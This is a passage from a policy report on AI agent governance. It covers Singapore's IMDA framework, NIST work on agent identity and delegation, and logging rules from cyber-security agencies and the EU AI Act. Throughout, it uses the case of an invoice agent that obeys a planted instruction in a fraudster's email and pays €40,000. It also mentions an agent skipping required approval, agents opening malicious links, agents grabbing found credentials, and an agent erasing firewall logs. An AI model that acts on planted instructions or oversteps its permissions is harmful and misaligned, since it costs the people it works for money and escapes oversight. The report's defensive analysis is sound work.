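IMDA cites Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and research groups, for further examples. The non-profit's report on detecting agent failures as they happen ties risk to the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the way the agent is built. The first two match IMDA's first two checkpoints. The citation shows that IMDA used the report, but the idea may have come from elsewhere, since banks and engineers have long used the same tests and OpenAI's white paper had already singled out large irreversible payments.

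The false invoice would trigger two of the checkpoints, because it asks for a payment and because a new account number for an old supplier is unusual. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and free of raw logs. The May version adds that they should make the risk clear, and that a company can require a written justification before a high-risk decision. If the clerk had to type a reason for trusting the new account, he would at least notice that the account was new.

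The May version also suggests ways to check for approval fatigue, such as measuring how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. IMDA says a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is as ambiguous here as it was for coding agents. Planting dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, would measure attention more directly.

### Controls, tests and users

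Much of the third dimension is ordinary software practice adapted to agents. Companies should test whether the agent picks the right tools and sends the right cases to a person, and repeat each test many times because an agent's behaviour varies. They should then release the agent gradually and monitor it in use. The manufacturer could send its agent fifty fake invoices containing planted instructions before connecting it to the bank, then start with a handful of suppliers.

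IMDA draws on *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) for the parts of an agent and the controls on each, and cites its framework repeatedly. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, and GovTech contributed to the May version. The research clearly reached policy in this case, but it only had to pass from one government agency to another.

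Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, also tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one trial, the agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it acted as if it had to pass on everything it had received. In another, the agent sometimes opened an arbitrary web address on instructions from a malicious chatbot. IMDA gives no failure rates, so the tests do not show how common these errors are.

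The fourth dimension concerns users. People who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with one need training in its typical mistakes and enough continued practice to do the job themselves. A clerk who has not matched invoices to orders for two years is less able to spot a false invoice. None of OpenAI's seven practices covers this, and IMDA's footnote cites an economics paper on generative AI at work.

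### The May 2026 update

IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026 and revised it on 5 June. The new version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds fifteen case studies, one of them IMDA's own. The acknowledgements list eight government bodies and about 60 other organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mastercard, Tencent and several banks. They do not list any universities, OpenAI or Anthropic, although the new reading list includes OpenAI's practical guide to building agents.

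Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, contributed the clearest example of graded autonomy. It replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before switching the agent on, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

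| Tier | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (60% of requests) | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the employee who made it confirms the solution; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 (30%) | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 (10%) | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

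Dayos decides the tier in advance, so the agent never has to judge whether an action is serious enough to stop for. Engineers also handle only 40% of the requests, which leaves more time for each. The scoring is the weak point, because Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. Withdrawing access from the wrong person doesn't recover whatever that person copied before the next audit.

Tencent's case study describes how its coding agent, CodeBuddy, handles approvals. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, but CodeBuddy requires new approval if an approved command looks suspicious, for example because someone has attached a second command to a routine download. It also explains complex commands in plain language so users can see what they are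 approving.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, described a payroll agent that does similar work to the manufacturer's. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers. The hardware blocks any action the credential does not allow.

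In the manufacturer's case, the spending limit might not have helped, since €40,000 could easily fall within a month's budget. Keeping account numbers away from the agent would have helped, because it could then have ordered a payment only to "supplier 312", and the money would have gone to the account already on file. The fraudster would have had to persuade whoever maintains the supplier records to change that account. The case study is a company's description of its own product and, like most of the others, gives no figures on failures.

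The new version also recommends fixed limits in software over instructions in a prompt. IMDA's case study applies this to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that launched with few security controls. Where possible, the surrounding system should enforce approval, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for it. Operator, for example, bought a dozen eggs without asking for approval. IMDA adds that some tasks don't need an agent and are better left to software that follows fixed rules. The manufacturer could let the agent read untidy invoices and have ordinary software refuse any account not in its records.

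GovTech's case study shows that the government ran into the same problem as the developers. GovTech first gave coding agents to its own staff, kept the agents away from critical systems and barred them from connecting to outside tools. Before extending the scheme to other government agencies, it let users run agents in a sandbox with fewer approval requests, partly to reduce the burden on the people who had to answer them.

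### Advice without penalties

Singapore's framework is advisory, although some writers describe it as binding. The ministry's press release describes it as guidance that recommends measures, which puts it at the "recommended" level of uptake. Kroehl writes that the framework "requires each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity", but the January text lists a unique identity among the practices that organisations "should consider". The words "cryptographically verifiable" first appeared in May, also as advice. The ministry may have encouraged the misreading, since the same press release mentions measures that organisations "need to put in place".

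A careless company can ignore the whole framework. Even a company that follows it may change little, because "should consider" demands so little. The manufacturer could consider requiring approval for payments, decide that it would slow things down, and still have done what IMDA suggested. The framework also doesn't require anyone to report whether they use it. IMDA invites case studies, but companies whose agents have gone wrong have little reason to send one.

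IMDA calls the framework a "living document" because the field is changing quickly and advice will need constant revision. The update supports this, since within four months the agency had added risks from groups of interacting agents, new payment protocols and advice on OpenClaw. A second reason, according to MDDI, is that Singapore wants guardrails that leave room for innovation.

Rapid change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute but a weaker reason to have no duties at all, because a law could require human approval for large irreversible payments and leave the method to a document that IMDA revises twice a year. The preference for voluntary advice therefore rests more on the second reason, and on a judgement that companies will manage the risks without the threat of a fine.

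The advice may still gain some force. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) presents the OpenClaw study as a sign of what regulators will come to expect, including strict access controls and human oversight of high-risk uses. This is a prediction, not evidence that any authority has acted on the framework. But a company that loses customers' money could find it awkward to explain why it ignored published government advice.

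### China, South Korea and Japan

Singapore took its more specialised ideas, such as levels of autonomy and recursive delegation, from papers that it cites. It could have found the more common ones, such as requiring approval for risky actions and giving agents only the access they need, almost anywhere. The specialised ideas would therefore be better evidence that the agent papers had also shaped policy elsewhere in Asia.

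China issued its own policy on 8 May 2026, between the two versions of Singapore's framework. The Cyberspace Administration (which regulates the internet), the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and the industry ministry signed it. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), this was the first time China had treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right, and not just as another use of language models.

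The official explanations point to a domestic origin. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the document carries out the State Council's "AI plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's answers to reporters, *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), an official began with products already on the market, such as assistants on mobile phones. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises an analysis by the business publication Caixin, which links the policy to an August 2025 target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

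Singapore's framework has no such target. It is guidance on safe use for companies that choose to use agents, whereas China's document is partly a plan to promote their use. Any rules on approval or permissions in China's document could have come from the country's existing regulation of AI and data. A lack of research citations would be weak evidence about whether research influenced those rules, since Chinese policy documents usually refer to earlier Party and government decisions.

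Companies may also have carried ideas between Singapore and China. Tencent and Alibaba Cloud both contributed to Singapore's update, and both have to follow Chinese policy at home. If Tencent's engineers described the same approval rules to officials in both countries, the two governments could end up with similar advice without having read the same papers. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but because it could have, a resemblance between the two documents would be poor evidence that research had spread.

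South Korea and Japan are even weaker tests of the papers' influence, because their main instruments deal with AI in general. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Singapore launched its framework, and unlike that framework it is binding. It requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which it defines mainly by field, such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Paying suppliers is not one of those fields, so the manufacturer's agent would probably fall outside that duty. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, are voluntary and, like Singapore's framework, meant to be revised regularly. They cover developers, providers and business users of all kinds of AI. The European Commission's draft law of 2021 already contained general principles of human oversight, so their presence in South Korean and Japanese policy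 does not show that officials there drew on the papers about agents.

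## Agent identity and authorisation at the US standards institute

NIST began working on agent identity in 2026. Like Singapore, it has so far concentrated on agents inside a company. It has postponed the problem researchers started with in 2024 and 2025, which is how a bank or a stranger can tell whose agent they are dealing with.

### Identifying one agent among many

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each AI "instance", roughly one chat session or one running agent with one user. The ID would be similar to the tail number on each Boeing 747, which leads to that aircraft's own maintenance and incident history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one.

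An ID would combine a unique identifier with "attributes", meaning any information that helps someone decide how to deal with the agent. These could include the company that runs the agent, its test results, past incidents and other agents it has started. If one agent started hundreds of others to run an influence campaign, an investigator who caught one of them could follow the links back to the original.

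Existing labels do less than this. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but when a clerk's agent logs in with her account, its actions look like hers. An API key, a code that a program presents to use another program's services, does not identify the same agent across services. If an agent only stated its name, an attacker could impersonate it by giving the same name.

Chan and colleagues also describe three ways an attacker could cheat an ID system. The attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures expose forgeries. Detecting a genuine ID on the wrong agent is harder, because the system has to tie the ID to what that particular agent sends. Even with all these protections, the bank would have to trust the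 issuer, because a valid signature would prove that the manufacturer issued its invoice agent's ID, but not that the test results listed in it were true.

The 2024 paper recommended only limited experiments. It described IDs as most useful where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. For example, a payment service could limit how fast agents without IDs may act, but should still let them use it. Some attributes would also need protection, since an agent's instructions may contain private details about its user.

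### From a manager's login to an agent's payment

An ID would show the bank which agent had ordered a payment, but not whether anyone had authorised the agent to do so. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to show that authorisation too. Chan co-wrote the paper, which builds on his work on IDs.

It also builds on two standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets you give an app limited access to your data on another service without sharing your password. If you allow a calendar app to read your bookings from an airline's website, for example, the app receives a token, a digital pass with limited rights. OpenID Connect adds reliable information about who you are, and many "sign in with" buttons use it.

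For the manufacturer's invoice agent, the researchers' scheme could work like this:

1. The finance manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who people are. The provider issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers the invoice agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, such as pay invoices of up to €50,000 to accounts in the supplier records until the end of the month. It can also give an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
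4. The agent sends the tokens to the bank with its payment order.
5. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation names this manager and this agent, and makes sure that it is still valid. It then compares the payment with the limits and either pays or refuses.

The false invoice for €40,000 would pass every identity check in this process, because the order comes from the manufacturer's real agent and the manager did authorise it. As with Terminal 3's payroll credential, the spending limit would not stop the payment. Only the restriction to known accounts would, provided the bank had the list of those accounts.

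How people write the limits therefore matters a great deal. South and colleagues prefer fixed rules enforced by ordinary software to instructions in a prompt, and Singapore's framework takes the same approach a year later. They concede that such rules can become long, need rewriting for each computer system and work poorly for open-ended tasks. They therefore recommend the rules for controlling which data and tools an agent may use. They suggest plain language as a convenient way to draft the rules, and recommend that a person decide unusual cases.

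Delegation also lets a service learn what an agent cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with an ordinary login. The patient's record includes a video assessment by a specialist, but the agent can only read text. It makes a recommendation without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had included information about the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video.

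### Standards that almost fit

OAuth was a sensible place to start, but two of its assumptions do not always hold for agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, these are that a person is present to give consent and that one program contacts one service. An agent may still be working hours after its user has gone home, and may have passed part of the job to other agents. Companies that use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the person's token, so the service cannot tell the two apart, or to give the agent a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

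An "on-behalf-of" token avoids the first of these. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorisation server issues a new token that identifies the agent and the user separately. The bank's records would then show that the invoice agent had acted for the finance manager, whereas a shared login would show only the manager.

SPIFFE, an open-source framework, addresses the more basic problem of how a running program proves what it is. It issues cryptographic identities to programs after companion software called SPIRE has checked them. The manufacturer's payment system could use this to confirm that a request came from the real invoice agent on the company's own servers, not a copy on somebody's laptop. OAuth would then govern what the agent was allowed to do.

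The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth. It has finished some additions to OAuth that suit agents and is still drafting others.

| Standard or draft | What it could do for the invoice agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Give the agent limited access without a password | IETF standard since 2012; version 2.1 was a draft in February 2026 |
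| OpenID Connect | Confirm which employee the agent works for | Finished and widely used |
| SPIFFE | Prove which program is making a request | Open-source framework, already in use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permit one payment of a set amount to one account | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession | Make a stolen token useless to a thief who lacks the matching key | IETF standard since 2023 |
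| Transaction Tokens | Carry the original limits along when the agent passes work to another program | In development in August 2026 |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments | Let programs recognise each other across different systems | In development in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let the company's login system vouch for access to another firm's software | In development in August 2026 |

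The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper on agent identity, which Singapore's framework cites, is a white paper, not a standard. According to shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity*, it separates what companies can already do from what remains unsolved, and offers four basic designs as starting points. Tobin South, lead author of the delegation research, edited the white paper.

### What NIST asked

NIST's first request for public comment on AI agents in 2026 was mainly about security. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* announced it on 12 January for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on advanced AI. CAISI asked about three risks: hostile material that an agent reads, models that someone has tampered with, and models that cause harm without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. It also asked how to limit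 and monitor an agent's access to the systems around it. Comments closed on 9 March and were to inform voluntary guidelines.

On 5 February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a separate paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE builds working examples of security systems from products already on sale. The paper proposed a demonstration project, and the NCCoE requested comments by 2 April. Some of the questions were practical, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to issue and withdraw the agent's keys. Harder questions included how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action.

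They also asked how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person and how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. These are the central problems of the 2025 delegation paper. The concept paper's list of standards begins with the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools), OAuth and OpenID Connect, all of which South and colleagues had discussed. But the concept paper names neither their work nor Chan's. The IETF had also published a standard for on-behalf-of tokens in 2020, so an identity engineer could have written the same questions without having read a paper on AI agents.

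CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month. *Who Is That Agent?*, by shiwani42, lists research on agent security and identity as one of the initiative's three aims, and health care, finance and education among the sectors it was meant to help. CAISI scheduled listening sessions for those three sectors in April, to learn what was holding back adoption and choose projects that would speed it up. This framing favours organisations that want to use agents. A hospital afraid to give an agent access to patient records has the kind of problem the sessions were meant to cover, but a supplier that loses money because of a customer's agent might not think to attend, because its problem is not a barrier to adoption.

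### Who answered

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses from across industry, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said the responses shaped the planned project.

One came from Pindrop, a company that sells technology for verifying callers and detecting fake voices. It argued that everything an agent does under a delegation depends on the moment a person grants that delegation. If a fraudster imitated the finance director's voice and talked the manager into authorising a new agent, the bank would still find every token valid. Pindrop has a commercial interest here, but the argument holds for any delegation scheme, including the one South and colleagues designed. Pindrop also welcomed NIST's focus on enterprises.

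In comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, asked for policy that could adapt as evidence about agents changed. They also suggested that organisations assess their own agents' risks, including by testing for attacks that manipulate an agent's goals. Under that approach, the manufacturer would assess its own invoice agent without the bank's involvement.

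The best sign that the delegation research reached NIST is the OpenID Foundation's (2026) response to the institute's January request. The foundation's group on AI and identity warned of a gap between what people and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have installed. It drew some of its answers from the October 2025 white paper, which South edited, so his research can be traced through that paper to a submission in NIST's public docket.

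Nothing in NIST's own proposals can be traced to the foundation's comment. The foundation responded in March, a month after the concept paper came out, so its comment cannot have influenced the paper's questions. It could have influenced what NIST wrote later, but in its August 2026 advice NIST draws on the comments as a group and attributes nothing to any one respondent.

### Advice on old mistakes

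NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* was the first substantial advice to come out of the comments. In it, Fisher and Galluzzo argued that companies were repeating security mistakes that identity specialists had spent decades trying to eliminate, and they discussed five of them.

The most basic is letting an agent use a person's login. Fisher and Galluzzo call this a common pattern, though they give no figures. It matters most where a business needs "non-repudiation", meaning proof of who ordered something, so that the person cannot deny it later. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the bank's record would show that the clerk had sent €40,000 to a fraudster, and she would have trouble proving otherwise.

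Permanent keys are another old problem, because people leave them in settings files and logs, where they are easy to find and anyone who finds one can use it. The post recommends credentials that work only for a particular service and expire quickly, which suits an agent that exists for only ten minutes.

Overly broad access is more dangerous with agents because they work fast and try unexpected routes. An agent may delete a whole dataset while pursuing a goal, or find a forgotten password and use it to gain more access. A company therefore has to clean up its old credentials as well as restrict the agent. An agent that runs on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account, has too much access and also shares the employee's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running local agents in a sandbox or similar enclosure.

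They also warn of approval fatigue, which they compare to an attack in which criminals who have stolen a password send the owner repeated login requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Instead of approving each request, the user could approve a "flight plan", a set of actions agreed in advance. This would work for the invoice agent if the plan listed the accounts it could pay, but a plan to "pay this week's invoices" would not prevent the fraud.

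The post's main recommendation is that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. This is close to what South and colleagues proposed. NIST has thus gone from asking about agent identity to making recommendations on it, though a blog post has less standing than formal NIST guidance.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post, written by Booth with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, came out on 27 October. The August post had promised that the next one would cover lasting principles for agent identity, so the series had moved from mistakes to design. The work remained a blog series, and in early November Galluzzo was still due to speak about a "planned" demonstration project.

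On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE offers a summary of the comments, invites more on a rolling basis, and still lists a draft project description as a future step. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since 29 September. It does not mean that the agents have become more capable. NCCoE plans to eventually publish a practice guide with an example system that companies can copy.

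NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, two of the five planned versions concern agents, one for single agents and one for several working together. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue to protect their own systems. If they also had to apply the agent versions, some of this advice would become a requirement for government, though still not for the manufacturer.

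### The company and everyone else

The concept paper limits the project to enterprise uses, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. Its examples are agents that help staff with calendars and documents, agents that respond to security alerts, and agents that write and release software. The first effort explicitly excludes identifying outside agents "from untrusted sources". Booth and colleagues say later rounds could cover public-facing agents or agents that individuals use, but they set no date.

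There are good engineering reasons to start there, since a company can require every agent on its network to carry a credential and refuse any that does not, but nobody can do this across the internet. According to the August post, when a customer's agent logs in with the customer's own password, a business may be unable to tell that it is an agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials that would stay tied to users, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo add that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

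A bank also can't rely on an agent's credential if the company behind the agent has no proper way to issue or revoke it. Like NIST, the delegation paper starts with a login system and a registered agent. On this reading, the enterprise project would build the first half of what the researchers wanted. It also avoids the privacy problems of showing information about an agent to every outside party it interacts with.

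The objection is that the people who most need to identify an agent are usually outside the company that runs it. If the manufacturer followed all of NIST's advice, its records would show which agent had paid the fraudster and which manager had authorised it. But the bank and the real supplier, still unpaid, would have to ask the manufacturer for those records, and it might not want to share evidence of its own mistake. Chan and colleagues wanted IDs partly so that an injured party would know whom to pursue without the company's help. They thought the best places to begin were payments and contact with real people, both of which usually involve someone outside the company.

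The restriction also excludes attackers' agents. A fraudster could use an agent to send false invoices to hundreds of manufacturers. The fraudster would be unlikely to give it an honest ID, but if most legitimate agents had one, recipients could treat a missing ID as a reason for caution and hold the invoice for closer review, much as Chan and colleagues suggested slowing payments by unidentified agents. This works only once many organisations recognise the same IDs, which an enterprise project does not need to achieve.

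Some readers who commented on NIST's August post made a deeper criticism. One, from the security company Hushmesh, argued that present identity systems work inside one organisation because everyone there already trusts its administrators, keys and servers. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust the others' arrangements without being able to inspect them. Hushmesh sells a different architecture, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the US government seems to have a similar problem. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said that the government had no unified way for its agencies to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The problem will be harder for separate companies, such as a manufacturer and a foreign bank, than for agencies of one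 government.

Another reader pointed out that an agent can have a known identity and valid permission at every step and still drift from what its user intended. The invoice agent did this within a single payment. A narrower permission could have prevented the €40,000 loss, but better identification would not have, inside the company or outside it. Identification makes it quicker to establish who is responsible afterwards, and under NIST's current plan the manufacturer would be able to do this before its bank or supplier could.

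## Activity records in cyber-security guidance and European law

An identifier can show which agent paid a fraudster. To find out why, an investigator also needs a record of what the agent read and did, and of who allowed it. Cyber-security agencies in five countries recommended detailed records in May 2026, and the EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems. The guidance and the Act both leave the records mostly with the companies that build or run the systems, whereas the researchers who proposed activity logs for agents also intended them for regulators and outside researchers.

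### What the researchers wanted recorded

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, assigns logging to both deployers and tool providers. The deployer sees all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so its log can show how the agent behaved overall. The provider of a tool, such as a bank's payment service, sees only the requests it receives but knows more about their effects. The paper suggests separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning, self-criticism and memory handling. The level of detail would depend on the risk. A summary might be enough for routine work, while a regulator could require a full record in a high-risk setting.

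Investigators would use the logs to trace the cause of a harm, and researchers would use them to study how agents behave in practice. Some of this work needs records that outlast the agent. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and then assesses the people it hired. Any bias might become clear only when someone compares hiring across many companies, perhaps years later.

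The paper also proposed limits on what each outsider could see. Some might get only summary statistics, others records without names, and others identifiable records if they showed a compelling need. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission provides a precedent. It collects identifying information about traders above a certain volume so that it can combine each trader's activity across brokers.

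### The record of one payment

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a detailed format for such records. They work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, and they designed the format mainly for agents that write programs. A record of the manufacturer's €40,000 payment, adapted from their format, could look like this.

| Field | What it would hold | What it would help establish |
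|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay the invoices that match our orders", with the user and time | What the company asked for |
| Material read | The fraudster's email and the matching order | Where the new account number came from |
| Model and software | The version of each | Which other agents may have the same weakness |
| Reasoning | A note that the finance director had confirmed the change | How the planted sentence affected the decision |
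| Tool call | An order to pay €40,000 to the new account | What the agent did |
| Identity used | The agent's own credential and the manager it acted for | Whose authority the bank relied on |
| Approval | None requested | That nobody checked the payment |
| Result | The bank's confirmation and payment reference | Which transfer to trace |
| Owner | The finance manager | Who answers for the agent |

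Kainan and Hershman argue that a transcript is of little use unless it identifies the outcome it led to, so their format ties each log to a result. The manufacturer could use the payment reference to go straight from its bank statement to the right session, when someone might otherwise have to search through everything the agent did that week.

Digital signatures expose any later edits to the record, but they do not show that it was complete or true, or stop anyone from deleting it. The format requires an accountable owner but makes the human reviewer optional, so a record can be valid even if it shows that nobody reviewed the agent's work. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and do not report on a system in use.

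### Advice from six cyber-security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate first published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it the same day. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July.

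The agencies treat poor accountability as a security risk in its own right. In one scenario, several agents share the work of approving a payment. One plans, another looks up information and a third carries out the plan. When the payment goes wrong, the logs are fragmented and the company cannot tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Running the task again may not reproduce the error, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Agents can also start sub-agents without their operators noticing, and tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors.

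The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build in comprehensive logging by default, with a single audit log for all exchanges between agents and tool-use logs that people can read. They also advise companies to log changes to agents' identities and permissions, and to use several independent monitoring systems to compare what agents report with the system logs.

The logs need protection from the agents. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has broad access to the company's files. The agencies therefore recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. Without these safeguards, an attacker who hijacked the manufacturer's invoice agent could have it erase the email that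 explained the payment.

The guidance sets no retention period for logs and does not call for companies to give them to regulators or researchers. It does encourage organisations to share threat information and their evaluation results.

Its strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices that arrive by email does not really fit that description, so a manufacturer following the advice could let its agent match invoices to orders but would leave the payments to a clerk.

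The low-risk rule fits awkwardly with the rest of the document. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence, and they later recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. Their conclusion is softer than the rule, since it advises organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expected many organisations to go further than they recommended and wanted to give them some protection. CISA's announcement omits the rule from its list of recommendations.

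The guidance advises organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber-security frameworks, and does not cite research on agent governance. It recommends that developers make each agent a "distinct principal", using the term that Saltzer and Schroeder defined in 1975. For investigating incidents, it recommends methods from academic safety engineering, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that look for causes in the interactions between people, software and equipment.

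### The software around the model

Much of this logging has to happen in the harness, or scaffolding, that connects a model to its tools. The harness handles each tool call, so it can record what the agent did even if the model's own account is wrong.

An update from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how organisations could use AI model harnesses to find and fix security flaws. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates the update to 13 July 2026. The agency thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for their advice, but the update did not cover logs. Eleven days later, the agency published a notice that listed logging of actions and outcomes, live monitoring and ways to halt an agent among the controls that organisations might use (Australian Signals Directorate,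 2026).

In September the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance on the harness, the software surrounding an AI model. The guidance explains how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk, according to the agency's announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. The agency has also urged organisations to put controls in the harness, iTnews reports in *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. If no model can reliably ignore a planted instruction, the manufacturer has to rely on the harness to limit and record what the agent does next.

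Records show that AI developers could contribute to the Australian advice through the July consultation, but there is no similar evidence for the academics who wrote about visibility.

Keeping the only copy of a record in the harness is unsafe, because an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to reach it. Kainan and Hershman suggest storing the logs elsewhere and having a separate system check them before the agent's work proceeds. The manufacturer's payment software, for example, could refuse any order that arrived without a complete record. This would prevent payments that nobody could later explain, though it would not have exposed the false invoice.

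### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the developer and the deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

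These duties cannot have come from the agent papers, since automatic logging was already in the Commission's 2021 draft. Negotiators later added the six-month minimum and reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, before *Visibility into AI Agents* came out.

These duties would probably not apply to the manufacturer's agent, because paying suppliers is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be covered, but the three articles leave much of the content of its logs unspecified and do not mention tool calls, reasoning or the identity an agent used. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

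Legislators could write a similar list for agents. A regulator might also argue that Article 12 already covers any tool call that could cause harm, because such a call is an event relevant to risk. Until someone settles the question, developers have to decide what to record.

The duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control, which leaves another gap. Suppose the hiring agent sends applicants' names to an outside service for background checks, and the service returns the wrong person's record. The service may hold the most useful log, but these articles do not require it to keep one unless it is the provider or deployer of a high-risk system. Chan and colleagues wanted tool providers to keep logs partly for this reason. Six months of logs may also be too little to detect the slow-building bias in their hiring example, although a regulator could argue that a hiring system's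 purpose requires a longer period.

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM, criticises the Act for offering no enforcement while an agent is running, and proposes its own system of live controls. The criticism is fair for the logging articles, which would require a record of a harmful action but would not prevent it. However, Article 14 requires that people can intervene in a high-risk system or stop it, so the criticism is less fair to the Act as a whole.

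### Records of reasoning

The joint guidance adopted part of the OpenAI white paper's proposal to make agents' activity, including their reasoning, legible to users. It advises companies to monitor agents' "internal reasoning" along with prompts, tool calls, memory and decisions, and to flag when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. Legibility is therefore at the "recommended" level.

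However, the guidance changes who benefits, because the agencies mainly want the organisation's own staff to detect faults and attacks. A customer dealing with a company's agent would not necessarily see the records.

Three items on the agencies' list (tool use, internal reasoning and memory) are also among the logs that Chan and colleagues proposed. This is weak evidence of influence, because any engineer might list these standard parts of an agent.

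The Australian government's guidance for its agencies on using AI agents, published as an addendum, comes close to the same idea. It calls for "auditable decision records", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* adds continuous monitoring for changes in behaviour. But a decision record could show only what the agent decided and who approved it, without any reasoning.

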